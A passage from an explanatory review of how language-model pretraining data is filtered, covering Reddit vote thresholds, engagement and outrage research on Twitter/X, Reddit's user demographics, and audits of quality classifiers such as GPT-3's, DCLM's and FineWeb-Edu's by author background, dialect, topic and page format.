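A threshold of 3 would exclude more than half of the posts in r/videos but well under half of those in r/kpop, where the typical post had 52 points. Korean pop fans may vote more generously or agree more about what they like, so their higher scores don't show that they share better videos. A page that appeals to an enthusiastic community therefore gets into a WebText-style collection more easily than one posted in a huge general forum. Video pages contain little text to train on, but the same differences between communities presumably affect links to articles.

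### Anger and the engagement feed

Other researchers have studied which content gets a response, mostly on Twitter, now called X. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that emotional language had a much weaker effect. In an earlier study of Twitter arguments, Brady and colleagues found that each word with both moral and emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20 percent, as described in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025). One theory is that moral language signals which group a person belongs to. If so, people share some angry tweets partly to show which side they are on.

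Such correlations may arise because people who enjoy angry politics follow angry accounts, whose tweets then collect more retweets. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants rated all of the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

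Twitter's ranking used predictions of what a user would do with a tweet, such as reply, retweet or linger on it for two minutes. The tweets it selected were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest ones, where a standard deviation measures how widely ratings normally vary. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

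The participants did not particularly want these tweets. When asked whether they wanted to see more like each one, they rated the ranked feed only slightly higher than the chronological feed overall (0.06 standard deviations) and rated its political tweets lower (−0.18). When Milli and colleagues picked each person's ten most wanted tweets out of the twenty or so, the resulting set was happier, less angry and less hostile. The drop in hostility came mainly from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

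This can be read as a contrast between what people respond to on impulse and what they want on reflection. But the survey answers may suffer from social desirability bias, since people who enjoy political fights may tell a researcher that they don't. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study captured their feeds once instead of over months.

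For votes on Reddit, the more serious problem is that people also engage with posts they disapprove of. An angry reply counts as engagement, and so does spending two minutes reading a post in horror. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separated likes from replies. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked the users about their own values, and had a language model label the values expressed in each post. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's values and those of the posts are ranked in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

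The accounts people followed expressed values fairly close to their own (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts did not (−0.15). The posts people liked matched their values, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and the posts they reposted matched better still (0.41 and 0.28). The posts they replied to had almost no match (−0.07 and 0.06). Replies were rare, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and their data on how people responded to posts covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

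Still, the result makes it risky to treat all forms of popularity as the same. Likes went to posts that expressed the values people claim for themselves. Filtering by likes would then shift a collection towards those values, while filtering by replies might shift it towards posts that provoke people. Filtering by likes is closer to the hypothesis about self-presentation, since the values people claim are part of how they present themselves. Reposts matched those values better than likes did, which is consistent with this, because a repost appears publicly under the user's name, whereas X had made likes private a few months earlier. Reddit votes are also normally private, so voters have little reason to use them to impress anyone.

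The study also found that X's ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules. It demoted posts about caring for others and posts about what psychologists call self-enhancement, which here means valuing status, success and power, not boasting. Because the ranking gives great weight to replies, these results don't show that readers disliked kindness. But they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that online attention goes to whoever looks most admirable.

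### Whether likes teach people to be outraged

Approval selects among things people have already written, but it may also change what they write next. Brady and colleagues tested this in a second study, published in Science Advances in 2021. They followed Twitter users over time and found that those whose outraged tweets had attracted more likes and retweets tended to express more outrage later. Experiments in which the researchers controlled the feedback had similar results. People also adjusted to the norms of their network. Where outrage was already common, they responded less to likes, presumably because they could see what their audience expected without learning it from their own feedback.

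If people learn from likes in this way, comparing popular posts with unpopular ones will understate the influence of likes. Somebody who has learned that outrage gets likes will put it into all of their tweets, including the ones that nobody likes. The unpopular tweets will then be much like the popular ones, so filtering them out will change little. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their comparison, since the chronological feed also contains any divisive tweets that Twitter's ranking has encouraged people to write.

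The same argument applies to the web. The raw crawl already contains habits that writers learned from votes and likes, so filtering by audience approval would be only partly responsible for them.

An outraged tweet may be self-presentation, implying that its author is a decent person who won't stand for cruelty, but it may also be an honest reaction to something outrageous. Counting outraged words can't separate the two, and neither study by Brady and colleagues shows that likes go to people who describe themselves flatteringly.

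### Who is voting

Reddit's votes come from a particular slice of the public, though a broader one than it used to be. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 American adults from January to June 2026. In that survey 25 percent of adults said they ever use Reddit, one point fewer than the year before, as Bonnett (2026) notes in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*. Age and education divide users from non-users most sharply in Pew Research Center's figures:

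| Group of US adults | Share who use Reddit, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 40% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 35% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| High school or less | 12% |
| Some college | 27% |
| College graduates | 36% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% |

Men now make up only slightly more than half of Reddit's adult users in the United States. College graduates are three times as likely to use it as people with no education beyond high school.

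WebText reflects the votes of people who used Reddit in 2017 and before. In 2016, only 4 percent of American adults used the site, and they were more likely than the general public to be young, male and liberal (Pew Research Center, 2016). Most of them got news there. According to Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, 71 percent of these news users were men, 59 percent were under 30, and 47 percent called themselves liberal, against 13 percent who called themselves conservative. Reddit's share of American adults then rose to 18 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2025, according to *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025). Applying the WebText rule to links from 2026 would therefore capture the preferences of a noticeably different public.

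Even these figures cover all users, not just voters. Someone who reads Reddit twice a year and never votes counts as much as someone who votes all day. The figures also leave out teenagers and everyone outside the United States. If Gilbert is right that most users leave the voting to others, the people who decide which links reach 3 points may be a small and unusual part of the audience. Demographics also don't show which writing those people reward. Young graduates might be especially likely to upvote polished self-promotion, or especially likely to downvote it.

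### Candour and conformity

Reddit gives people an unusual way to be candid, because anybody can open a throwaway account, use it for one embarrassing post and abandon it. The karma from that post doesn't go to the author's usual account, so the author has less to gain from looking good. In a 2014 study of Reddit's mental-health communities, Munmun De Choudhury and Sushovan De found that posts from throwaway accounts drew more involved and emotional replies than other posts did. In those communities, at least, readers responded to people who revealed things they might have hidden elsewhere.

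That finding concerns the tone of replies, and the results from X suggest that replies and votes can go to different posts. The communities also exist so that people can talk about their troubles, so disclosure is expected there and a candid post may be following the local rules. Candid writers can also still try to make themselves look good. They can admit to a small fault to seem honest, or tell a story of being wronged that leaves out their own part in it.

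Hu and colleagues provide more evidence that readers reward posts that fit in with a community. About a fifth of the Reddit posts in their collection copied the title of the YouTube video almost word for word, and posts whose titles differed more from the original had higher average scores. Keener users might have both written better titles and chosen better videos, so the researchers compared pairs of posts about similar videos with similar numbers of views, and then pairs in which the less popular video had received the more popular post. The successful titles tended to be more emotional, use a richer vocabulary and suit the habits of the subreddit. A language model trained on such pairs picked the more successful title 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

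Voters on a wrestling forum will favor different things from voters on a political one, so there may be no single personality that Reddit rewards. Open self-promotion seems to do badly, since the median score in r/SmallYoutubers is 1 point, but that forum is a poor test because it is full of people promoting their own channels. The matched-pair method could settle more of this if researchers compared posts in the same community, on the same topic and at about the same hour, that differ in how flatteringly or candidly the author appears.

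### From likes to three points

The evidence is strongest that votes and likes reward emotional force, hostility to political opponents and conformity to a group's habits. None of these is the same as making oneself look kind, modest or wise, although moral outrage and conformity can both serve that purpose. The evidence that audiences reward self-presentation is therefore indirect. It makes it plausible that they reward some kinds, but does not establish which.

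Much of the evidence on votes and likes transfers poorly to WebText. Karma doesn't count replies or time spent on a post, so filtering by karma may not favor anger the way Twitter's feed ranking does. Reddit voters also respond partly to the post's title, which never enters WebText. A shrewd, emotional title can get a dry government report past the karma threshold, but the model trains only on the report.

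The low threshold of 3 points weakens the effect of any preference that remains. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of all links lead to angry articles, and that 50 percent of these reach 3 points, compared with 40 percent of other articles. Angry articles then make up about 24 percent of the collection. If a much higher threshold let through 2 percent of angry articles and 1 percent of others, angry articles would make up a third. Popularity studies usually cover the most popular posts, where small preferences have added up over many votes, so their results apply more directly to models trained on the most popular tweets than to models trained on this collection.

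They also apply better to the ELI5 answers in DCLM's reference corpus, where people voted on the text itself. Because answers compete for votes, herding and a writer's knowledge of what the audience likes can have more influence. But an answer only has to beat the other answers to the same question, and sometimes there are only two.

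## Whose writing the classifiers keep

Which text a quality classifier keeps depends on who wrote its examples. Reddit's users chose the links in OpenWebText, the public copy of GPT-2's training set, but Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of its 311,000 web domains (about 3,100 sites) supplied 75 percent of the documents. Ten sites, including the BBC, the Guardian and the New York Times, supplied more than a tenth. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium are also common, but the researchers expect formal writing to dominate.

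### High school newspapers

To find out whose writing a classifier favours, researchers need text whose authors they know something about, and most web pages contain very little of that information. Gururangan and colleagues used US high school newspapers. A school's address can be matched to census figures on local house prices, education and population. The genre also stays roughly constant, which largely avoids comparing different kinds of writing.

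They collected articles from schools that used the same website template and kept those published between 2010 and 2019 by schools with at least 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools. They scored each with their rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, which had correctly sorted about 92 percent of unseen test documents into reference text or ordinary crawl. Student articles mostly scored below professional news, as one would expect.

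To compare schools, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 968 schools with sufficient data. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how a school's average changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. One point here means 0.01 on the classifier's scale.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the county's population in rural areas | −0.069 | Schools in an entirely rural county score 6.9 points lower than schools in an entirely urban one |
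| Share of local adults with a degree | +0.059 | Each extra 17 percentage points of graduates goes with 1 more point |
| Median home value | +0.010 per doubling | Where homes cost twice as much, scores are 1 point higher |
| Number of students | +0.006 per doubling | A school four times as large scores about 1 point higher |
| Public school | +0.015 | Public schools score 1.5 points above private ones |

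Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, the first three coefficients predict a gap of about 11 points between two hypothetical schools. One is in a county that is 80 percent rural, in a neighbourhood where 20 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The other is in an entirely urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000.

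The model's R² is 0.14, so all the characteristics together account for 14 percent of the variation in schools' average scores. The rest comes from things the model leaves out, such as what the students chose to write about. A school's neighbourhood alone is therefore a poor predictor of its score.

It is also hard to tell which characteristic matters. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school, the effect of home values shrank and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, home values and the rural share both lost significance, and the vote share had a strong negative coefficient (−0.114). Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. The researchers left voting out of their main model because they found wealth and geography more plausible influences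 on students' writing than their parents' politics. That judgment seems reasonable, but their results don't establish it. The link with local education is the safest finding because it held in all three models.

Gururangan and colleagues list several other limits. Their schools are not a random sample, since the poorest may have no website and the richest may have built their own. The regression leaves out areas where the median home costs $1 million or more because the census figures stop there. The figures describe a neighbourhood, not the student who wrote the article, and one ZIP code can contain several very different schools. Teachers may have shaped some articles. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as social media posts.

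### How a few points grow

The GPT-3 selection rule magnifies a gap of a few points. Under that rule, a page with score s has a (2 − s)^−9 chance of staying in the training set. The chance is 0.46 percent for a page that scores 0.18 and 0.65 percent for one that scores 0.25. This difference of 7 points, about the size of the rural coefficient, makes the second page 42 percent more likely to stay. A difference of 11 points, as between the two imaginary schools, would make it 75 percent more likely.

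This is an illustration for single pages, not an estimate of how much more urban than rural writing GPT-3 learned from. The curve is so steep that a few high-scoring articles make up most of what is kept, and an average score hides them. If ten articles all score 0.2, each has about a 1 in 200 chance of being kept. If eight score 0 and two score 1, the average is the same, but the two high scorers are certain to be kept. The scores also come from a rebuilt classifier, and OpenAI's original may have scored the same articles differently.

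### Elections, sport and the word "I"

Subject matter affects scores far more than location does. Gururangan and colleagues had software sort 10,000 student opinion pieces into ten topics, then estimated each topic's effect on the score relative to food and restaurants. Pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and pieces about sport 25 points higher. Music added 11 points and film 6. Pieces about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored 6 points lower. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, whatever its subject.

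The penalty for using first- or second-person pronouns is modest by comparison, at about 5 points. An opinion piece about the election that uses "I" would still score about 35 points higher than an equally long, impersonal piece about Christmas. But the selection rule magnifies the 5-point penalty too, so a page that drops from 0.50 to 0.45 becomes about 26 percent less likely to stay.

The researchers reproduce two articles with very different scores. One, which scored 0.001, is a profile of a student about to graduate, who describes plans for college, remembers a silly English class and advises younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work. Almost all of it is a teenager telling the whole school what kind of person they are. The other, which scored 0.99, is a news-agency-style report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick. The GPT-3 rule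 would keep about one page in 500 with a score like the first and nine in ten with a score like the second.

Exam essays show a similar but less clear pattern. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for people who speak another language. The classifier's scores were only weakly related to examiners' grades (a correlation of 0.12), but they varied widely with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. The researchers note that the travel question tends to draw out personal experiences. That can't be the whole explanation, because essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04, and that question doesn't call for stories about oneself.

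The classifier's scores also don't match other standards of literary or factual quality. Among books that won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction. News from reliable and unreliable outlets scored similarly. A story from an unreliable outlet claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

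### Ten million websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader group of authors than high school students. It uses 10.3 million English-language sites from Common Crawl that have an "about" page, where the site's owner introduces themselves. Software extracted the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "mother". The researchers then applied ten filters to another page picked at random from the same site, rather than to the introduction.

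Four of the ten filters were quality classifiers with the same design and negative examples. They differed only in their reference corpus, so any disagreement between them must come from that corpus. The four corpora were pages linked on Reddit, pages that Wikipedia cites, Wikipedia's own articles, and the GPT-3 mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit links and books. The other six filters were a Wikipedia perplexity score, a set of heuristics and four programs that detect English.

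Lucy and colleagues tried two cutoffs. A strict one kept only the top 10 percent of pages, and a lenient one removed only the bottom 10 percent. If a person's role made no difference, about 10 percent of pages from every role would survive the strict cutoff, and about 10 percent would fail the lenient one. These were the extremes for two of the classifiers:

| | Reference corpus: pages linked on Reddit | Reference corpus: pages Wikipedia cites |
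|---|---|---|
| Most often kept by the strict cutoff | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%), data scientists (35%), software engineers (34%) | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%), co-writers (30%), historians (30%) |
| Most often removed by the lenient cutoff | Home inspectors (31%), residential property specialists (27%), estate agents (25–26%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%), crafters (24%), people who furnish homes for sale (22%) |

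The first classifier favours pages by people who write about topics Reddit's users like to read about. The second favours pages by people who report, record or take part in public events. The two differ less in what they remove. Both remove many home inspectors' pages, and the Reddit-link classifier also removes 21 percent of quilters' pages. The GPT-3 mixture favours both groups, keeping 38 percent of correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers' pages, and it removes a third of home inspectors' pages.

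Lucy and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers partly filter by subject matter. For roles with high scores, such as data scientist, pages that used more of the role's own vocabulary tended to score higher still. For the lowest-scoring roles, such as home inspector, using more of it made no difference or lowered the score. Many of the rejected pages were presumably advertisements, which model developers might want to remove, but removing them also leaves less training text about subjects such as damp and wiring.

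Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. Across the four classifiers, the correlation between an occupation's average score and its prestige rating in surveys ranged from 0.17 to 0.23. Squared, these correlations mean that prestige could account for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in average scores. Salary did not correlate significantly with scores from any of the four. The prestige and salary data come from the United States, but the website owners live all over the world.

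Lucy and colleagues also found no general link between a filter's scores and a country's gross domestic product. Three filters seemed to show a weak link, but it disappeared when the researchers left out China, which has a huge economy and whose pages often scored lowest. This is a limited test of whether filters favour rich people, because a large poor country can have a bigger total output than a small rich one. Programs that detect English showed clearer regional differences. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. In a pipeline that checks language first, these writers' pages can be removed before a quality classifier runs.

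### People, companies and blogs

Lucy and colleagues expected the classifiers to prefer organisations, which can pay for editors. They found the opposite. The last column of this table compares individuals and organisations with the same interests:

| Reference corpus | Individuals' pages kept by the strict cutoff | Organisations' pages kept | Topics in which individuals scored significantly higher |
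|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked on Reddit | 14% | 9% | 86% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | 15% | 8% | 92% |
| Wikipedia articles | 12% | 9% | 60% |
| Pages Wikipedia cites | 11% | 10% | 32% |

Part of the explanation is that many of the organisations were businesses, whose pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages, even on the same subject. Individuals' pages may have scored well mainly by comparison with product lists.

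The exception is the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. It scored individuals significantly higher than organisations in only a third of topics, and slightly lower overall once the researchers controlled for topic, region and length. Wikipedia's editors presumably cite newspapers, universities and government agencies more readily than personal sites, so the classifier learned from fewer personal pages.

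Blogs are the closest thing in this data to everyday self-presentation. One of the 50 topics consists of sites whose most typical words include "blog", "like" and "love". The Reddit-link classifier gave unusually many of their pages very high or very low scores. The strict cutoff kept 18 percent of them, and the lenient one removed 16 percent. The classifier trained on Wikipedia's references removed 21 percent, more than for any other topic. Blogs also had the lowest scores of all topics when Wikipedia's own articles were the reference corpus, after controls for length, region and type of owner.

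The same two Wikipedia-based classifiers removed about twice the expected share of pages by people who called themselves "mommy", and the one trained on Wikipedia's articles did the same for "mama" and "momma". Neither classifier's ten most-removed roles included a word for a father. Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure gender. People who introduce themselves as "mama" probably write about family life more than most parents with websites do, so subject matter may explain this result too.

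### Dialect

In a 2026 review, Ziems and colleagues still cite the school newspaper study and *AboutMe* as evidence that quality filters leave out certain communities and subjects. Both studies predate the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. Later audits cover these classifiers but sort text by its dialect or by the people it mentions, because its authors are unknown.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, though not all, African Americans speak. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. The researchers ran 16 filters on web texts that a dialect detector had labelled as African American Language and on an equal number labelled as White Mainstream English. The filters included DCLM's classifier, FineWeb-Edu's and one trained on pages linked on Reddit. Thirteen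 of the 16 were more likely to remove the texts labelled as African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference corpus, even though Wikipedia's articles are in mainstream English.

Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American Language finished datasets contain. The detector found it in 0.03 percent of FineWeb documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which was selected from FineWeb, the share fell to 0.0009 percent, about a thirtieth, which means the selection depended on dialect or something associated with it. The share was 0.01 percent in DCLM's finished dataset and 0.18 percent in RedPajama's lightly filtered second version.

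These figures depend on a detector that was designed for tweets and makes many mistakes. Three speakers of African American Language checked a sample of its results from C4, another collection based on Common Crawl. They found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of the texts that the detector rated at least 90 percent likely to be African American Language. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of filters used a lower threshold of 80 percent, so it probably included a lot of this material too, which a good quality filter ought to remove. The African American texts were also about a third shorter on average, and the GPT-3 classifier, at least, gives shorter texts lower scores.

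A second experiment used transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics instead of the detector's web results. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations. But the experiment had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect. Together, the results make a penalty likely, but its size is unknown.

The surviving text may also misrepresent speakers of African American Language. The annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-made, and others came from companies' social media accounts that used the style to sell something. A model trained on this material learns the dialect partly from imitations.

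### Gender and region

Audits by gender have had to rely on the people a text mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) matched names in Common Crawl pages to a database of 10.8 million people, then ran seven filters. A quality classifier modelled on WebText removed 45 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33 percent of those of Western women. The figures were almost the same for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, at 43 percent for men and 33 percent for women. A classifier modelled on Wikipedia removed far fewer mentions, 15 percent for Western men and 13 percent for Western women. A list of banned words removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women (4.2 percent) than of Western men (2.3 percent).

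The quality classifiers in this test did not make women less visible relative to men. But the database lists only people notable enough to have an entry, and a woman may well have written the page about a famous man. The results therefore don't show whether the classifiers are more likely to keep men's or women's writing.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited filters for toxic or sexual language instead. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. A word list like this can reject a sentence for a single word, whereas a quality classifier scores the wording of a whole page, so evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

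*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor by region of origin and cultural topic. Some regions have more than a hundred times as much text on these topics as others. The labels cover only the pages that remain after filtering, so the imbalance may come from the web itself rather than from the filtering.

### The institutional voice

Several of these findings suggest that quality classifiers remove writing in which people present themselves. The graduating student's profile scored almost zero, and Wikipedia-based classifiers removed personal blogs unusually often. The pages that various classifiers removed most also included those of estate agents, wedding planners and jewellery designers, who all have to sell themselves to strangers. If a model learned to describe itself too favourably from people trying to make a good impression, these pages would be an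 obvious source, and filters like these leave fewer of them in the training set.

The pronoun result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Gururangan and colleagues counted any text that used "I", "we" or "you" even once, so "We will help you find your dream home" would count as much as a confession. The study also covered only student opinion pieces, where a writer who avoids "I" may be reporting on something more newsworthy.

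Classifiers that favour individuals' websites over organisations' can still give low scores to people who write about themselves, because an individual's website need not be personal. A software engineer's site may consist of programming tutorials, and a historian's of essays about the Ottoman Empire. Both have a named author who reveals little about their own life.

Text that scores well generally sounds institutional, even when one person wrote it. It reports on public events, explains a subject or records somebody's career. People can also use this kind of writing to present themselves favorably. A mayor's official biography, written in the third person by an assistant, may flatter the mayor more than a mother's blog flatters her, and an impersonal style can make a writer look like an authority. Filtering may therefore remove openly personal writing, whether candid or boastful, and keep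 less obvious self-promotion.

None of these audits rated pages for candour or flattery, so they can't show whether the personal writing that classifiers keep is more flattering than the personal writing they remove. The simplest version of the hypothesis is that filters fill the training set with people showing themselves at their best. The audits make this less likely for classifiers modelled on Wikipedia. The case against it is weaker for classifiers modelled on Reddit links, which kept more personal blogs than average at the strict cutoff. It is weaker still for DCLM's classifier, because people who answer questions on ELI5 often address the reader directly, and a classifier trained on their answers may well give higher scores to pages that use the word "you".

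## What the classifiers respond to in a text

Audits of authors don't show which properties of a text affect its score. A software engineer's website may score well because of its subject, its tutorial format, or its sentence style. To separate these explanations, researchers have either changed one property of a text and scored it again, or sorted the pages a classifier keeps by subject and type of text.

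### The same facts in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, add none, leave names and dates unchanged, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. Then they scored both versions of each page with three classifiers that predict educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. One was FineWeb-Edu's and the other two were Nvidia's.

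| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose past a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the figures from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives that figure for NemoCurator Mixtral. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens that the strict version of FineWeb-Edu keeps.

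One of the pages is a review by someone who had just drunk "one of the most perfect cups of teas". The rewritten version attributes this opinion to "a user" and puts the brewing times under a heading. Rewriting raised the page's FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass if the builder rounds scores to whole numbers. The score for a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, did not rise.

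The rewritten text keeps the tea drinker's enthusiasm and claims about the tea, but a narrator now reports them, and the score is more than two points higher. This fits the small penalty for "I" and "you" in student articles, although the rewriting changed much more than pronouns.

Some of the increase is legitimate. Under the instructions that produced FineWeb-Edu's ratings, pages earn points for coherent and well-organised writing, so tidying up a rambling page should raise its score somewhat. But the third point is only for pages that introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and a tea review contains no more of those after rewriting than before. The experiment also didn't test another style, such as that of a friendly blog post, so it can't separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from that of fluent prose in general. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did find that mean scores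 rose in all 26 subject areas they tried, with 20,000 pages in each.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the language model whose ratings FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates. Three students rated each of 100 pages by the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a model from the same family. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most under rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may well be smaller. Still, a small classifier trained to copy generous ratings would be stricter than the model that gave them only by accident.

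### Subjects and kinds of page

Rewriting tests show what can change a score, but not which pages a filter keeps. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a tool for describing those pages. It assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as a tutorial or a product page. A large language model labelled about 100,000 pages, and small classifiers learned to reproduce its labels. Topic and format are nearly independent of each other.

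The researchers labelled a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl that had already passed heuristic rules and deduplication. They then took the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens according to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and separately according to DCLM's, and counted what was in each selection. These are some of the formats, as shares of the text:

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's selection | DCLM's selection |
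|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge articles (neutral, as in Wikipedia) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
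| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Blogs, comments, reviews and personal "about" pages, in which individuals mostly speak for themselves, together make up 34 percent of the unfiltered text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cuts that share to 21 percent, while DCLM's raises it to 40 percent. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, also describes DCLM's text as the more conversational of the two.

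DCLM's increase comes mainly from comment sections, whose share grows by half, and a little from blogs. Personal "about" pages, whose only purpose is self-presentation, fall to less than half their original share under DCLM and to about a seventh under FineWeb-Edu. Both classifiers also remove most product pages, and DCLM's removes most of what organisations write about themselves. Both therefore select against the most open forms of self-promotion, whether the author is a person or a company.

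The classifiers also change the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu's classifier quadruples the share of history and nearly quadruples that of science and technology, while entertainment falls to a fifth of its former share and social life to about a quarter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), written by the classifier's builders, reports a similar shift towards education and history and away from entertainment, travel and business. DCLM's classifier doubles the share of science and technology, but it also slightly increases the share of entertainment and increases that of games by half. The two classifiers also select documents from different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the documents each rated highly in one crawl and found that only 368 of the top 1,000 web domains were common to both.

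Fewer blogs and reviews mean less text written from a personal point of view. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, rated about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training collection, for features of storytelling. One was focalization, the degree to which a text presents events through a particular person's perspective. Average focalization was high in personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections and creative writing, and also on Reddit. Wikipedia scored low on focalization and high on dates and periods. But passages within one format differed almost as much as passages in the whole collection, so a change in the number of blogs gives only a rough idea of how much first-hand experience remains. Focalization also doesn't measure whether a first-hand account is candid or flattering.

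Some of the material FineWeb-Edu cuts is useful. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) found opinionated writing, including reviews and opinion blogs, surprisingly useful as training text.

### How much topic and format explain

Wettig and colleagues next asked how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, and how much from choosing the best pages of each kind. They measured the proportions of topics and formats in each classifier's selection, then drew random pages from the unfiltered collection in the same proportions. For example, a random personal blog page about health replaced a high-scoring one. They trained a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on each version and averaged its scores on nine tests.

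| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random pages in the filter's proportions | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Pages the classifier chose | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the gain that the proportions recover | 84% | 35% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average by 2.6 points, and copying only its proportions of topics and formats raised it by 2.2, or 84 percent as much. Copying the proportions of either topics or formats alone recovered only about a third of the gain. The percentages are rough because they come from differences of a few points between small models.

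The 84 percent refers only to test scores, not to the share of the classifier's decisions that topic and format explain. Wettig and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text, using perplexity, where lower is better. The model trained on unfiltered text had a perplexity of 12.1, the one trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions had 12.9, and the one trained on the classifier's own choices had 14.7. The pages the classifier chose must therefore differ considerably from ordinary pages on the same topics and in the same formats, even if the difference adds little to test results. Similarly, the personal blogs that make up a quarter of DCLM's selection are not a random sample of blogs.

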